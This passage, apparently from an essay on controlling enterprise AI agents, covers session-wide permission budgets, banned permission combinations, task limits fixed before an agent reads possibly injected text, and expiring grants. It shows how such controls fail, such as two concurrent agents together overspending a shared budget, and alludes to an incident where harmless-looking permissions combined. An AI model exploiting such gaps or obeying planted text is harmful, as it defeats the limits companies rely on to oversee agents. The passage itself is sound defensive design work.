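The other reply is to limit the whole session. Bounded Agents, which Zhou and Zhang also describe, keeps a history of the agent's actions and rejects forbidden combinations or spending beyond a budget. The company might let the invoice agent look up any contract it needs but block it from drafting more than €50,000 in payments a day or sending external mail after reading payroll. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* similarly combines a limit on each role's permissions with permissions for the current task and a list of prohibited combinations. Such a list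 could have stopped GitLost, where each permission looked harmless by itself.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes limiting permissions for the whole task before a coding agent reads any files or tool results, so that text planted in them can't influence the limit. Any agents that help with the task get permissions within the same limit. This seems a good answer to the objection, because a company can often say what a task should never involve even when it can't list everything the task will need. A limit that is too tight still stops legitimate work, so the company needs a person who can loosen it.

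A shared budget also has to work when agents act at the same time. Suppose €5,000 remains and two agents both check the balance before either drafts a €4,000 payment. Both see enough money, and together they draft €8,000 in payments. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee for Bounded Agents assumes the system decides on one action at a time. *Provable Authority* (2026) instead reserves the amount before issuing a single-use credential, so the second agent would find only €1,000 left.

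Permissions granted during a task should expire when the task ends. Otherwise an agent that is granted one more each week will have 52 extra permissions after a year, even if there was a good reason to approve each one. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* already recommends temporary credentials and giving an agent access only when it needs it. The company could let the invoice agent keep its four standing permissions and have any other expire when the invoice that required it is finished.
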